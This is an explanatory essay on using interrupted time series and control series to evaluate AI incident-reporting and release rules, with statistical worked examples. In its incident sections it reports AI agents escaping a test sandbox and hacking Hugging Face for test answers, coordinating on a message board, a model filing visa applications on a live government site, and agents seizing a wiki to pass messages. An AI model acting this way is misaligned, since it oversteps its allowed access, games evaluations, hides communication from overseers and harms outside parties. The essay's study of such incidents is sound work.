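# Did an AI rule change recorded harms? Interrupted time series with control series, and the problem of fast-changing capabilities

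## AI rules, incident records and the comparison that is needed

Since 2025, authorities in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI companies to report harmful incidents and, in some cases, to keep certain products off the market. Over the same years, several databases have collected accounts of harm from AI systems. Because a rule starts on a known date, researchers can compare monthly incident counts before and after it and ask whether the rule caused any change.

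In an invented example, a database records 40 incidents in the month a rule starts and 48 in the same month a year later. An opponent of the rule points to the eight extra incidents. A supporter replies that people used AI far more by then, and that the count would have risen further without the rule. Both may have their facts right, but neither has an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, and the two counts alone cannot provide one.

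A harmful event is one in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, whether or not anyone records it. A recorded incident is a harmful event or near miss that appears in a database or official register. The recording share is the fraction of harmful events that are recorded in this way. Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in miles, users, images or queries. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. If incidents rise from 40 to 48 while the number of users doubles, the rate per user falls.

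Rules also differ in how they affect the count. A reporting rule requires firms to tell an authority about incidents. A release rule is a law or company policy that limits which models or features are released, when, or to whom, such as the EU's ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A release rule that works should reduce harmful events. A reporting rule first changes the recording share, so it can raise the count even when it works as intended. The same eight extra incidents might therefore be evidence that a reporting rule is working or that a release rule is not.

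### How an event gets into a record

The AI Incident Database collects news stories, submitted by specialists and members of the public, about AI systems that did harm, and groups all the stories about one event into a single entry. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the database is incomplete because journalists cover only some events and some of their stories are never submitted. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that all the world's reporting amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities" of the people affected. He also attributed part of the growth in entries to closer press attention.

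Booth reports that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which makes the 2024 total about two and a quarter times that of 2022. By October 2025, the year's total had already passed the total for all of 2024, so the monthly pace was at least a fifth higher. However, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the series from 2012 to 2024, carries a warning that the database keeps revising past years. The newest months are therefore probably the least complete, and a recent rule can appear to have reduced the count when some incidents have not been entered yet.

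The total also combines largely unrelated kinds of incidents. Reports of malicious use of AI, especially for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, according to Booth, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. A rule on self-driving cars could be fully effective without noticeably changing the total.

MIT uses a language model to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database from the press reports behind it. The model sorts entries by cause, type of risk, risk level under the EU's AI Act and severity across 13 categories of harm. MIT reports that the model's classifications match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other. Some misclassifications remain, and MIT advises users to treat the trends as indicative. The classification makes narrower series possible, but it adds no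 events, so events that the press missed are still missing. Systems that their developers had not yet deployed accounted for no more than a few per cent of entries in any year, which matters for the rules described below.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that also draws on press articles. The monitor labels an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm could have occurred. According to a note on each entry, an AI system writes the event summary and the reasons for the label.

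Official registers differ in that the company itself usually files the report. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the office's portal, where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The law behind the portal exempts those reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The EU also treats companies' filings about their most powerful models as confidential. To build a monthly series from either register, an outside analyst depends on the totals the authorities choose to release. US federal regulators do collect crash reports on automated vehicles, but those cover a single product.

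### The reporting rules in force in December 2026

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act falls on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the text, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and gives 2 August 2025 as the start date. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An analyst could therefore use either August 2025 or August 2026 as the start date, and would have to say beforehand which one should have changed companies' behaviour.

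The threshold is a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) summarises these as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Act also includes serious harm to the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has also said, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

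The Act's other duty concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred, and requires those authorities to pass the reports on to the Commission.

This duty, set out in Article 73, seems to be formally in force but to have almost nothing to apply to yet. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. The recitals of European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the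 Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and kept its original date of August 2026. But section 1 of Chapter III determines which systems count as high-risk, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III, with other high-risk systems following in 2028. A study that took August 2026 as the start of high-risk reporting and looked for a change in the count would be testing a rule that had not yet begun to operate.

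California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the trade site Forkast. It requires frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but in either case only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that markedly raises such a risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. A committee of the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion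 in damage.

SB 53 also has a clause that could distort later incident counts. Under the codified text at Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, even if they don't require companies to report to California. If it does, companies could comply by reporting only to the federal government, and the number of reports in California's register could fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

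The federal position changed in the autumn of 2026, though by how much is open to argument. In mid-September Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed at AI incidents, though an AI incident could trigger more general duties. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people of leaked personal data. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force considers this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's statement named no penalty or means of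 enforcement.

The federal demand for incident reports is not based on any statute or published regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, and the system through which companies would report had not yet been built. The next day, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance for developers. Its central term is "control incident", which Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromising the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines near misses. If *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent,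 is correct, the task force advised agencies in mid-November to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports. The federal requirement therefore has a start date but no settled threshold, and its incentives may have changed about five weeks after it began.

Reporting time limits affect monthly counts because an event can be reported in a later month than it occurred. These limits vary considerably. Two more states join at the start of 2027 with a definition close to California's.

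| Rule | In force since | Time limit for a report | Source for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay; under the EU's code of practice, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | The Next Web |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, on paper | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | European Commission |
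| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Fischer and Presta |
| US federal requirement | 9 October 2026 | Immediately | Hoefer |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Fischer and Presta |

### One event in several records

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Few AI incidents have had as much publicity, so this one should be easy to record.

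The hack did not have to be reported to California's register. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the agents had been taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research group, uses this contrast to argue that both regimes have gaps and that mandatory reporting should extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

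It is unclear whether European law obliged OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that Article 55 is tied to market access, which suggests that OpenAI had no duty to report. OpenAI's statement that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released supports this argument. Fischer and Presta raise a different doubt, that the attack caused none of the harms on the Act's list. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If the doubters are right, OpenAI chose to report without being required to, and a company in the same position next year could lawfully stay silent. A count of EU reports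 would then partly measure companies' willingness to report voluntarily.

The OECD monitor records the event at least twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, covers the attack itself. A month later, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers it again, along with escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by Alabama. The July entry classes the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is one of the harms that Fischer and Presta think it did not cause. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align the Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, so the disagreement is over how to apply similar wording to the same facts. The attack would clearly have been a control incident under the federal guidance of October.

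Once an event qualifies for an incident record, someone must still decide how many incidents it counts as and which month it belongs to. In the case that prompted the federal requirement, an Anthropic model under test submitted one visa application through a live State Department website in May 2026 and 19 more in August, and Anthropic told the department in October. That could count as one incident or 20, and a monthly series could place it in May, August or October. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages. The company confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. The Commission has received a report on the wiki but will not say when.

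### What an interrupted time series does

An interrupted time series estimates the counterfactual, which is how many incidents would have been recorded without the rule. The analyst estimates the trend in monthly counts from well before the rule and extends it past the start date. The gap between this projection and the actual counts is the estimate of the rule's effect, which may be a sudden step, a gradual change in the trend, or both. Researchers usually fit the trend with a regression, but the method does not require one.

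The same rise from 40 to 48 incidents a month can suggest that the rule reduced incidents, had no effect or increased them, depending on the trend before the rule. Suppose the count in the invented database had been growing by 50% a year, the rate Booth reports for 2022 to 2024. It would have risen from 40 to 60 within the year without the rule, so 48 looks like a substantial reduction. If the count had been growing by 20% a year, the slowest rate consistent with Booth's figures for 2025, it would have reached 48 anyway, and the rule would seem to have had no effect. If the count had been flat, the rule would seem to have added eight incidents a month.

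The method needs data from the months before the rule, which the official registers lack. California had no register of critical safety incidents until SB 53 created one. The press-based databases go back far enough, but they largely cover different events from those the reporting rules target. About half of their recent entries, by MIT's classification, concern systems that generate video, voices or images, and very few concern systems still under test. The period after the rules is also short. By early December 2026, Article 55 had been in force for 16 months, SB 53 for 11 and the federal requirement for less than two.

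Another weakness is that the estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed around the start date. A new video model might come out that month, or newspapers might start covering AI accidents after a spectacular case. If either moves the count away from its earlier path, the analyst will wrongly attribute the change to the rule. A control series guards against this because those other changes affect it but the rule does not. It could count incidents of the same kind in a place where the rule does not apply. If the control series also drops below its earlier path in the same months, the rule cannot have caused the shared drop, and the analyst subtracts that drop from the estimate. The evidence that the rule caused a drop is stronger when the control series stays on its earlier path.

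The comparison then depends on finding a control series that is affected by the same disturbances but not subject to the rule. Such a series is hard to find for frontier AI. OpenAI answers to the EU, California and the US federal government for much the same models, and if it changes its testing or reporting to satisfy one of them, the change may well show up in the records of the other two.

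## Four views on what incident records can show about a rule

Researchers who work with AI incident records disagree about how much the records can show about a rule's effect. Some would correct the counts statistically and then estimate the effect. Others distrust the counts and would have experts interpret them, or would use the records to study how companies and governments respond to harm. A sceptic can object that AI changes too fast for any comparison to work. Several policy researchers think the answer depends on better data, which rules must require companies to supply. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

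### Correcting an imperfect count

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harmful events per unit of exposure × exposure × recording share

A raw count depends on the number of users, the rate of harm per user and the share of harms recorded, which is why Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn against treating it as a measure of danger. But to compare two years, an analyst needs to know only whether the recording share changed, not how large it was. A database that records one event in ten in both years gives the same ratio between the years as one that records everything. In the invented example, if the number of users doubled and the recording share stayed the same, the rise from 40 to 48 means that the rate of harm per user fell to 60% of its earlier level.

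Public health agencies have long worked with late reports, uneven testing and bursts of press attention, and during the COVID-19 pandemic governments had to act on case counts they knew were incomplete. Abraham and colleagues borrow three of the agencies' corrections. They use the usual delay between an event and its report to estimate how many recent incidents are still missing, a technique called nowcasting. They also adjust for exposure, using miles driven for self-driving cars in California. Nobody counts the uses of deepfake software, so for deepfakes they use the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. Finally, they adjust the deepfake series for press attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake".

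Each correction depends on how well its stand-in tracks the quantity it replaces. A popular tool may produce few harmful images. Searches for "deepfake" may also rise because there are more deepfakes, and adjusting for them then removes part of the harm the analyst wants to measure.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) applied a simple before-and-after design to AI in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They used more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around a model's safeguards, that another team had gathered from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. In June 2023, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made such prompts harder to use. The researchers projected the earlier rise in prompts past June, compared it with the decline that followed, and treated the gap as an illustration of what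 regulation by companies or governments can do.

The design is appropriate, but the evidence is weak because the projection rests on about six months of data and has no control series. People may have lost interest in sharing jailbreaks or moved to private channels, and either would look the same as a successful update. Prompts aimed at another company's chatbot could have served as a control, provided frustrated ChatGPT users did not switch to that chatbot.

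### Asking experts, or asking a different question

After building their statistical corrections, Abraham and colleagues concluded that these and all similar models were "inadequate for risk determinations". They argue that incident databases cannot measure risk unless we also know how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported. Their test on self-driving cars supports this, since the press-based record agreed with California's mandatory crash reports barely more often than expected by chance.

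They would instead give the corrected figures to a panel of experts on the technology. The panel would place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no evidence of occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. Experts can use facts that a monthly series lacks, such as a company's launch in a new city or its withdrawal from the market.

The public will get such verdicts anyway, sometimes casually made. In early 2026, Daniel Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues see this as a reason for experts to make these declarations carefully.

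However, a phase is a coarse way to judge a rule. If a panel moved a harm from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated" after a rule began, the change would be consistent with a successful rule, but it would not show what caused the improvement or how large it was. Panel members would also know when the rule began and might expect an improvement. In the demonstration on self-driving cars, the researchers served as the panel.

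Another response to weak counts is to stop using them to measure harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the AI Incident Database is not a "map" of the underlying incidents. But a press article may be good evidence of how a company, a victim or a legislator reacted to a harm, even if it doesn't reliably show how often that harm occurs. A rule's effect might appear in those reactions. The researchers suggest using the database to follow how different parties behave under the EU's AI Act.

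Their own results indicate what data such a study would have. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, and editors had marked 48 of them as having drawn a response, based on 163 reports. Only five of those reports contained a direct official statement from the developer or the organisation using the system. Many of the others recorded reactions from people who were not responsible for the harm. For example, after pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, the reports covered reactions from parents, the school, the police and members of Congress. Incidents with no known developer or user organisation, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses.

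These observations about accountability are useful, but 48 incidents are too few for a monthly series. Controversy also attracts press coverage and official responses, so studying responses does not avoid the selection problem.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched reports on 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for signs that organisations had followed the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework. In 77.1% of cases they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use. This figure cannot measure the Act's effect, because the sample starts four years before the EU adopted the Act and the high-risk duties still apply to almost nothing. It could at best serve as a baseline.

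Organisations complied at least partly with the monitoring duty in 87.5% of the incidents they had detected themselves, against 5.3% of the rest. This contrast, the study's most striking, is also partly a result of its method, because the researchers used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the organisation was monitoring.

### The objection that AI changes too fast

Projecting a past trend is reasonable for road deaths because next year's cars and drivers will closely resemble this year's. AI systems may change too much from year to year for such projections. A capability shift is a change in what available AI systems can do that is large enough to alter the number or kind of harmful events. If such shifts happen every few months, the old trend reflects products that people no longer use. An analyst projecting trends from 2024 incidents would not have expected hundreds of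 AI agents to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

A comparison group may not help either. Two countries can receive the same new model in the same week but differ in how many people adopt it and how they use it. The model could then raise incidents more in one country than in the other, and the analyst would mistake the difference for an effect of the rule.

No author named here states this objection as their own position. The nearest statement comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" about the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their book *AI Snake Oil*. Their point is harder to apply to common harms such as deepfakes, for which Abraham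 and colleagues had 296 incidents to work with.

Long-range forecasts further support the objection. The OECD's monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and 844 in the peak month of early 2024. Cebrian and colleagues used data up to October 2024 to project three scenarios for 2030. The monthly figure passes 2,500 in the worst scenario, reaches about 1,000 in the middle one, and falls below the level at the time of the study in the best.

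These scenarios assume that regulation lowers the number of incidents, so they are not evidence that it does. The researchers describe the worst case as unchecked adoption of AI, the middle case as regulation that slows growth, and the best case as strong oversight. They produced the projections by exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its own past and gives the most weight to recent months. The standard form of this method has no term for regulation, and the data end before the reporting duties in Europe and California began.

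The objection is weaker over short periods. A forecast for 2030 has to hold through the release of many new models, while a comparison of the three months before and after a ban may span only one release or none. The objection also applies to opponents of a rule, who cannot cite rising incidents as proof that it failed if no counterfactual is possible.

### Rules that produce their own data

Much of this disagreement arises because nobody designed the records for evaluation. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) write, "Inconsistent data creates meaningless data." They studied reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left gaps and figures that analysts could not compare. The two main public databases of AI incidents classify harms differently, so their figures can't be compared either.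 Dixon and Frase want a common classification, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from others and a channel for the public.

Experts differ on which rules count as incident reporting. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues listed China as having no incident reporting requirement. A few months later, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, named China as one of only two jurisdictions with such a requirement, because a 2023 regulation makes companies report illegal content to the government. A researcher who wanted to compare countries with and without a reporting rule would first have to decide which rules count.

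Other industries have data that AI incident records lack. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. With such an estimate for each year, an analyst could check whether the share of collisions recorded had changed. According to Abraham and colleagues, companies that test self-driving cars in California must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile. The AI reporting duties described in the previous section cover incidents but not use, so they provide no denominator for a similar rate.

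Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems seldom both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because a company that fears a fine has a reason not to report. If a regulator raises penalties, the share of incidents recorded may therefore fall just when the analyst needs it to stay constant. An analyst cannot use a new register to measure the effect of the law that created it, but can use it to establish the pre-trend, the course of the series before a rule starts, for the next law.

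### How much evidence lawmakers should wait for

A political dispute about how much proof a rule needs underlies the question of method. In November 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy". Many came from critics of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The calls implied that lawmakers had no evidence of catastrophic risk and should not regulate it until they did. The investor Martin Casado similarly argued for waiting until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. This caution is partly sensible, because a law that keeps a product off the market is certain to have costs, even when its benefits are uncertain.

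Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof delays the rules that would produce the evidence needed to meet it. They point out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

Their argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule. Incident reporting is one of the 15 measures they recommend.

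The two camps disagree less about reporting rules than their rhetoric suggests. One of the articles that Casper and colleagues criticise, by seventeen authors, required strong evidence only for "highly committal policy" and called for incident reporting. The camps disagree more sharply about release rules. Incident counts can inform that debate for frequent harms such as deepfakes, but they are of little help with catastrophes. A count of events that kill more than 50 people will probably be zero before and after a rule, whether or not the rule does any good. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

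### Where the views divide

Whether an incident record can show a rule's effect depends first on how well the trend before the rule predicts the months after it. If the prediction is too poor to serve as a baseline, the analyst needs to find a place, product or type of harm for comparison that the same new models affected but the rule did not.

There may be too few recorded incidents to judge the effect of a single rule. Pooling results from several rules might help, but the average effect of a deepfake ban and a crash-reporting order might not describe either one. Even a precise estimate would cover only recorded incidents, so someone would still have to check whether the count tracks harm. If a much more capable model comes out soon after the rule takes effect, that might invalidate the comparison or only make the estimate less certain.

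## Projecting the trend from before the rule

Suppose the count in the invented example had been growing by 3% a month until the rule began. Twelve more months of that growth would have taken it from 40 to 57 (40 × 1.03^12), so the 48 incidents recorded a year later are 20% above the old level but 16% below the trend. Researchers express the comparison with the trend as a rate ratio, the observed count divided by the expected one, here 48/57, or 0.84.

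A modest change in the monthly growth rate can reverse the result:

| Monthly growth before the rule | Expected after a year | Rate ratio | Apparent effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 1.06 | 6% more incidents |
| 1.5% | 48 | 1.00 | None |
| 3% | 57 | 0.84 | 16% fewer |
| 5% | 72 | 0.67 | 33% fewer |

An analyst has to estimate the growth rate from noisy monthly counts. Even with two years of data before the rule, and counts that stray from the trend only by chance, the 95% confidence interval for growth in this example would run from about 1.9% to 4.1% a month. The expected count could then be anywhere from 44 to 74. Since 48 falls within that range, the 16% shortfall is compatible with a rule that had no effect.

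### The regression

Comparing one month with a projection ignores the other months since the rule. Researchers usually fit a segmented regression instead, which uses every month and allows the trend line to jump and to change slope when the rule starts. For counts, a standard form is:

log E[Y_t] = a + b·t + c·Post_t + d·(t − T)·Post_t + log(exposure_t)

- Y_t is the number of incidents in month t, and E[Y_t] is its expected value. Because the equation is in logarithms, the terms multiply the count, so a steady b means steady percentage growth.
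- a is the logarithm of the incident rate in month zero, where the series starts.
- b is the monthly growth before the rule. Growth of 3% corresponds to b = log(1.03), or about 0.03.
- T is the month in which the rule starts. Post_t equals 0 before that month and 1 from then on.
- c is the jump at the start of the rule. The rate ratio in that first month is e^c.
- d is the change in monthly growth after the rule, and (t − T) counts the months since it began.
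- log(exposure_t) converts the count into a rate. It has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that twice as much use brings twice as many incidents.

Without exposure data, growth in use becomes part of b. The projection then assumes that use would have kept growing at its old pace.

Setting c and d to zero gives the counterfactual, and the rate ratio k months after the start is e^(c + d·k). In the example, c + 12d must equal log(0.84), or about −0.17. Incidents might have dropped by 16% soon after the rule began and then resumed their 3% monthly growth, or they might not have dropped at all, with growth slowing from 3% to 1.5% a month. Both paths end at 48 incidents, so we can only tell them apart using the counts from the months in between.

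*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), multiplies d by t instead of (t − T). The fitted lines are the same, but c becomes the gap between them in month zero, long before the rule. If growth merely slowed from 3% to 1.5% in a series that began two years before the rule, c would be about 0.34, and a careless reader would report that incidents jumped by 41% when the rule started. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of 153 studies of drug use, found 15 that misinterpreted the coefficient in this way. Only 60 of the 153 both set out their model and interpreted it.

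### Deciding on the shape of the effect beforehand

An effective rule might produce a sudden drop, a slower rise, both, a delayed change or a temporary one. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose among these before looking at the outcome, based on how the rule should work. Their example is Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Earlier evidence suggested that the immediate risk to the heart from smoke disappears quickly, so they looked for a sudden drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events and found one of 11%.

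An analyst who tries every shape and keeps the best fit will often mistake chance for an effect. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests of different shapes on one series are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%.

For AI rules, even the direction of the expected effect can differ, since a release rule should lower the count of recorded harms and a reporting rule may raise it. Someone who could choose the expected shape of the effect after seeing the data could present a rise, a fall or a delayed fall as success.

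Rules that take effect gradually are the hardest to judge. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, warned that this design can detect only "abrupt and decisive changes", because a slow reform is hard to tell apart from everything else that is changing. The EU's AI Act is close to this kind of slow reform, since its obligations start in stages over several years.

### Noise, seasons and late reports

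The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that the variance equals the mean. A series that averages 40 incidents a month would then have a standard deviation of about 6, so months with 34 or 46 would be common. Real counts usually vary more, which is called overdispersion. In the deepfake series that Abraham and colleagues studied, the variation was 1.85 times what would be expected under a Poisson model. They attribute the excess to viral cases, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, and use a negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter to account for it.

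Ignoring overdispersion makes an estimate look more precise than it is. When Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected for it in the Italian data, the estimated drop stayed at 11%, but the confidence interval for the rate ratio almost doubled in width, from 0.864–0.925 to 0.839–0.953. The ban still had a clear effect, partly because Italian hospitals recorded 600 to 1,100 of these admissions every month. Few AI incident series would still show a clear effect after losing that much precision.

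Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, since a burst of press interest in March may last into April. Because of this autocorrelation, 24 months of data contain less information than 24 independent observations would. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual remedies. The Prais-Winsten method estimates how much of each month's error carries over into the next and removes it before refitting the line, while the Newey-West method keeps the original line and adjusts the margin of error.

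These remedies only partly solve the problem. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) simulated 800 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets for each. Every method got the size of the effect right on average but underestimated the autocorrelation, so the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. The standard test for autocorrelation was unreliable unless the series was long and the autocorrelation strong. The simulations used continuous measurements, not counts, so they are only a rough guide to incident data.

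Seasonal patterns are easier to handle. Comparing the same month in two years, as the invented example does, removes a regular yearly cycle. If the analysis instead compares the months just before a rule with those just after, the regression needs a term for each calendar month or a smooth yearly wave to account for the cycle.

Late reports could account for nearly all the apparent effect in the example. If 15% of the incidents from its final month had not yet entered the database, the complete count would be about 56, almost exactly on the trend. How long an analyst should wait depends on the type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, whereas 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the record within four months. Their nowcasting multiplied the newest month's deepfake count by up to five. At that multiple, one extra news story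 adds five incidents to the estimate, so it is safer to leave the newest months out of any test of a rule.

### How much of the past to use

Researchers disagree about how many months an interrupted time series needs. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, cites rules of thumb of three, eight or ten observations on each side of the change. In his simulations, series with ten observations in total gave unreliable results. With 20 in total and moderate autocorrelation, a sudden change had to be about 30% for the analysis to detect it four times out of five.

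An analysis of a series of that length would usually miss a 16% reduction. Linden's series also varied relatively little, with random variation of about 10% of the starting level, compared with 16% for a Poisson count of 40. After the first 11 months of California's SB 53, an analysis could detect a large effect at most.

Adding older data makes the trend estimate steadier, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against it where the trend itself has changed, as it has for deepfakes. The AI Incident Database recorded about one deepfake incident every five months until mid-2020, nearly seven a month in 2023 and 2024, and 13 a month between February and September 2025. A single growth rate fitted to all those years would not describe any of them well.

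Abraham and colleagues show how much the projection depends on the choice of model. They used three common forecasting methods to extend the same deepfake series by twelve months from September 2025. One assumed that incidents would settle near a new plateau and predicted 8.8 a month. Another continued the recent growth and predicted 16.4. The third assumed a return towards the long-run average and predicted 2.6. If a rule had started that September and the database had then recorded nine incidents a month, the rule would seem to have had no effect under the first forecast, to have nearly halved incidents under the second, and to have more than tripled them under the third.

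### When a rule follows an unusually bad year

In 1955, 324 people died in road accidents in Connecticut, the state's highest toll of the decade. On 23 December Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days, for 60 days after a second conviction, and indefinitely after a third. He threatened not to reappoint local judges who were lenient. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 in the same months of 1955. Road deaths for the year fell to 284. Ribicoff called the programme "definitely worthwhile" and said it had saved 40 lives, a 12.3% reduction in deaths.

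In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross examined the same figures as part of a series from 1951 to 1959, which made the drop look much less impressive. The drop was less than half as large as the previous year's rise. It was the largest fall in the series, but only slightly larger than those of 1952, 1954 and 1958, when there was no new crackdown.

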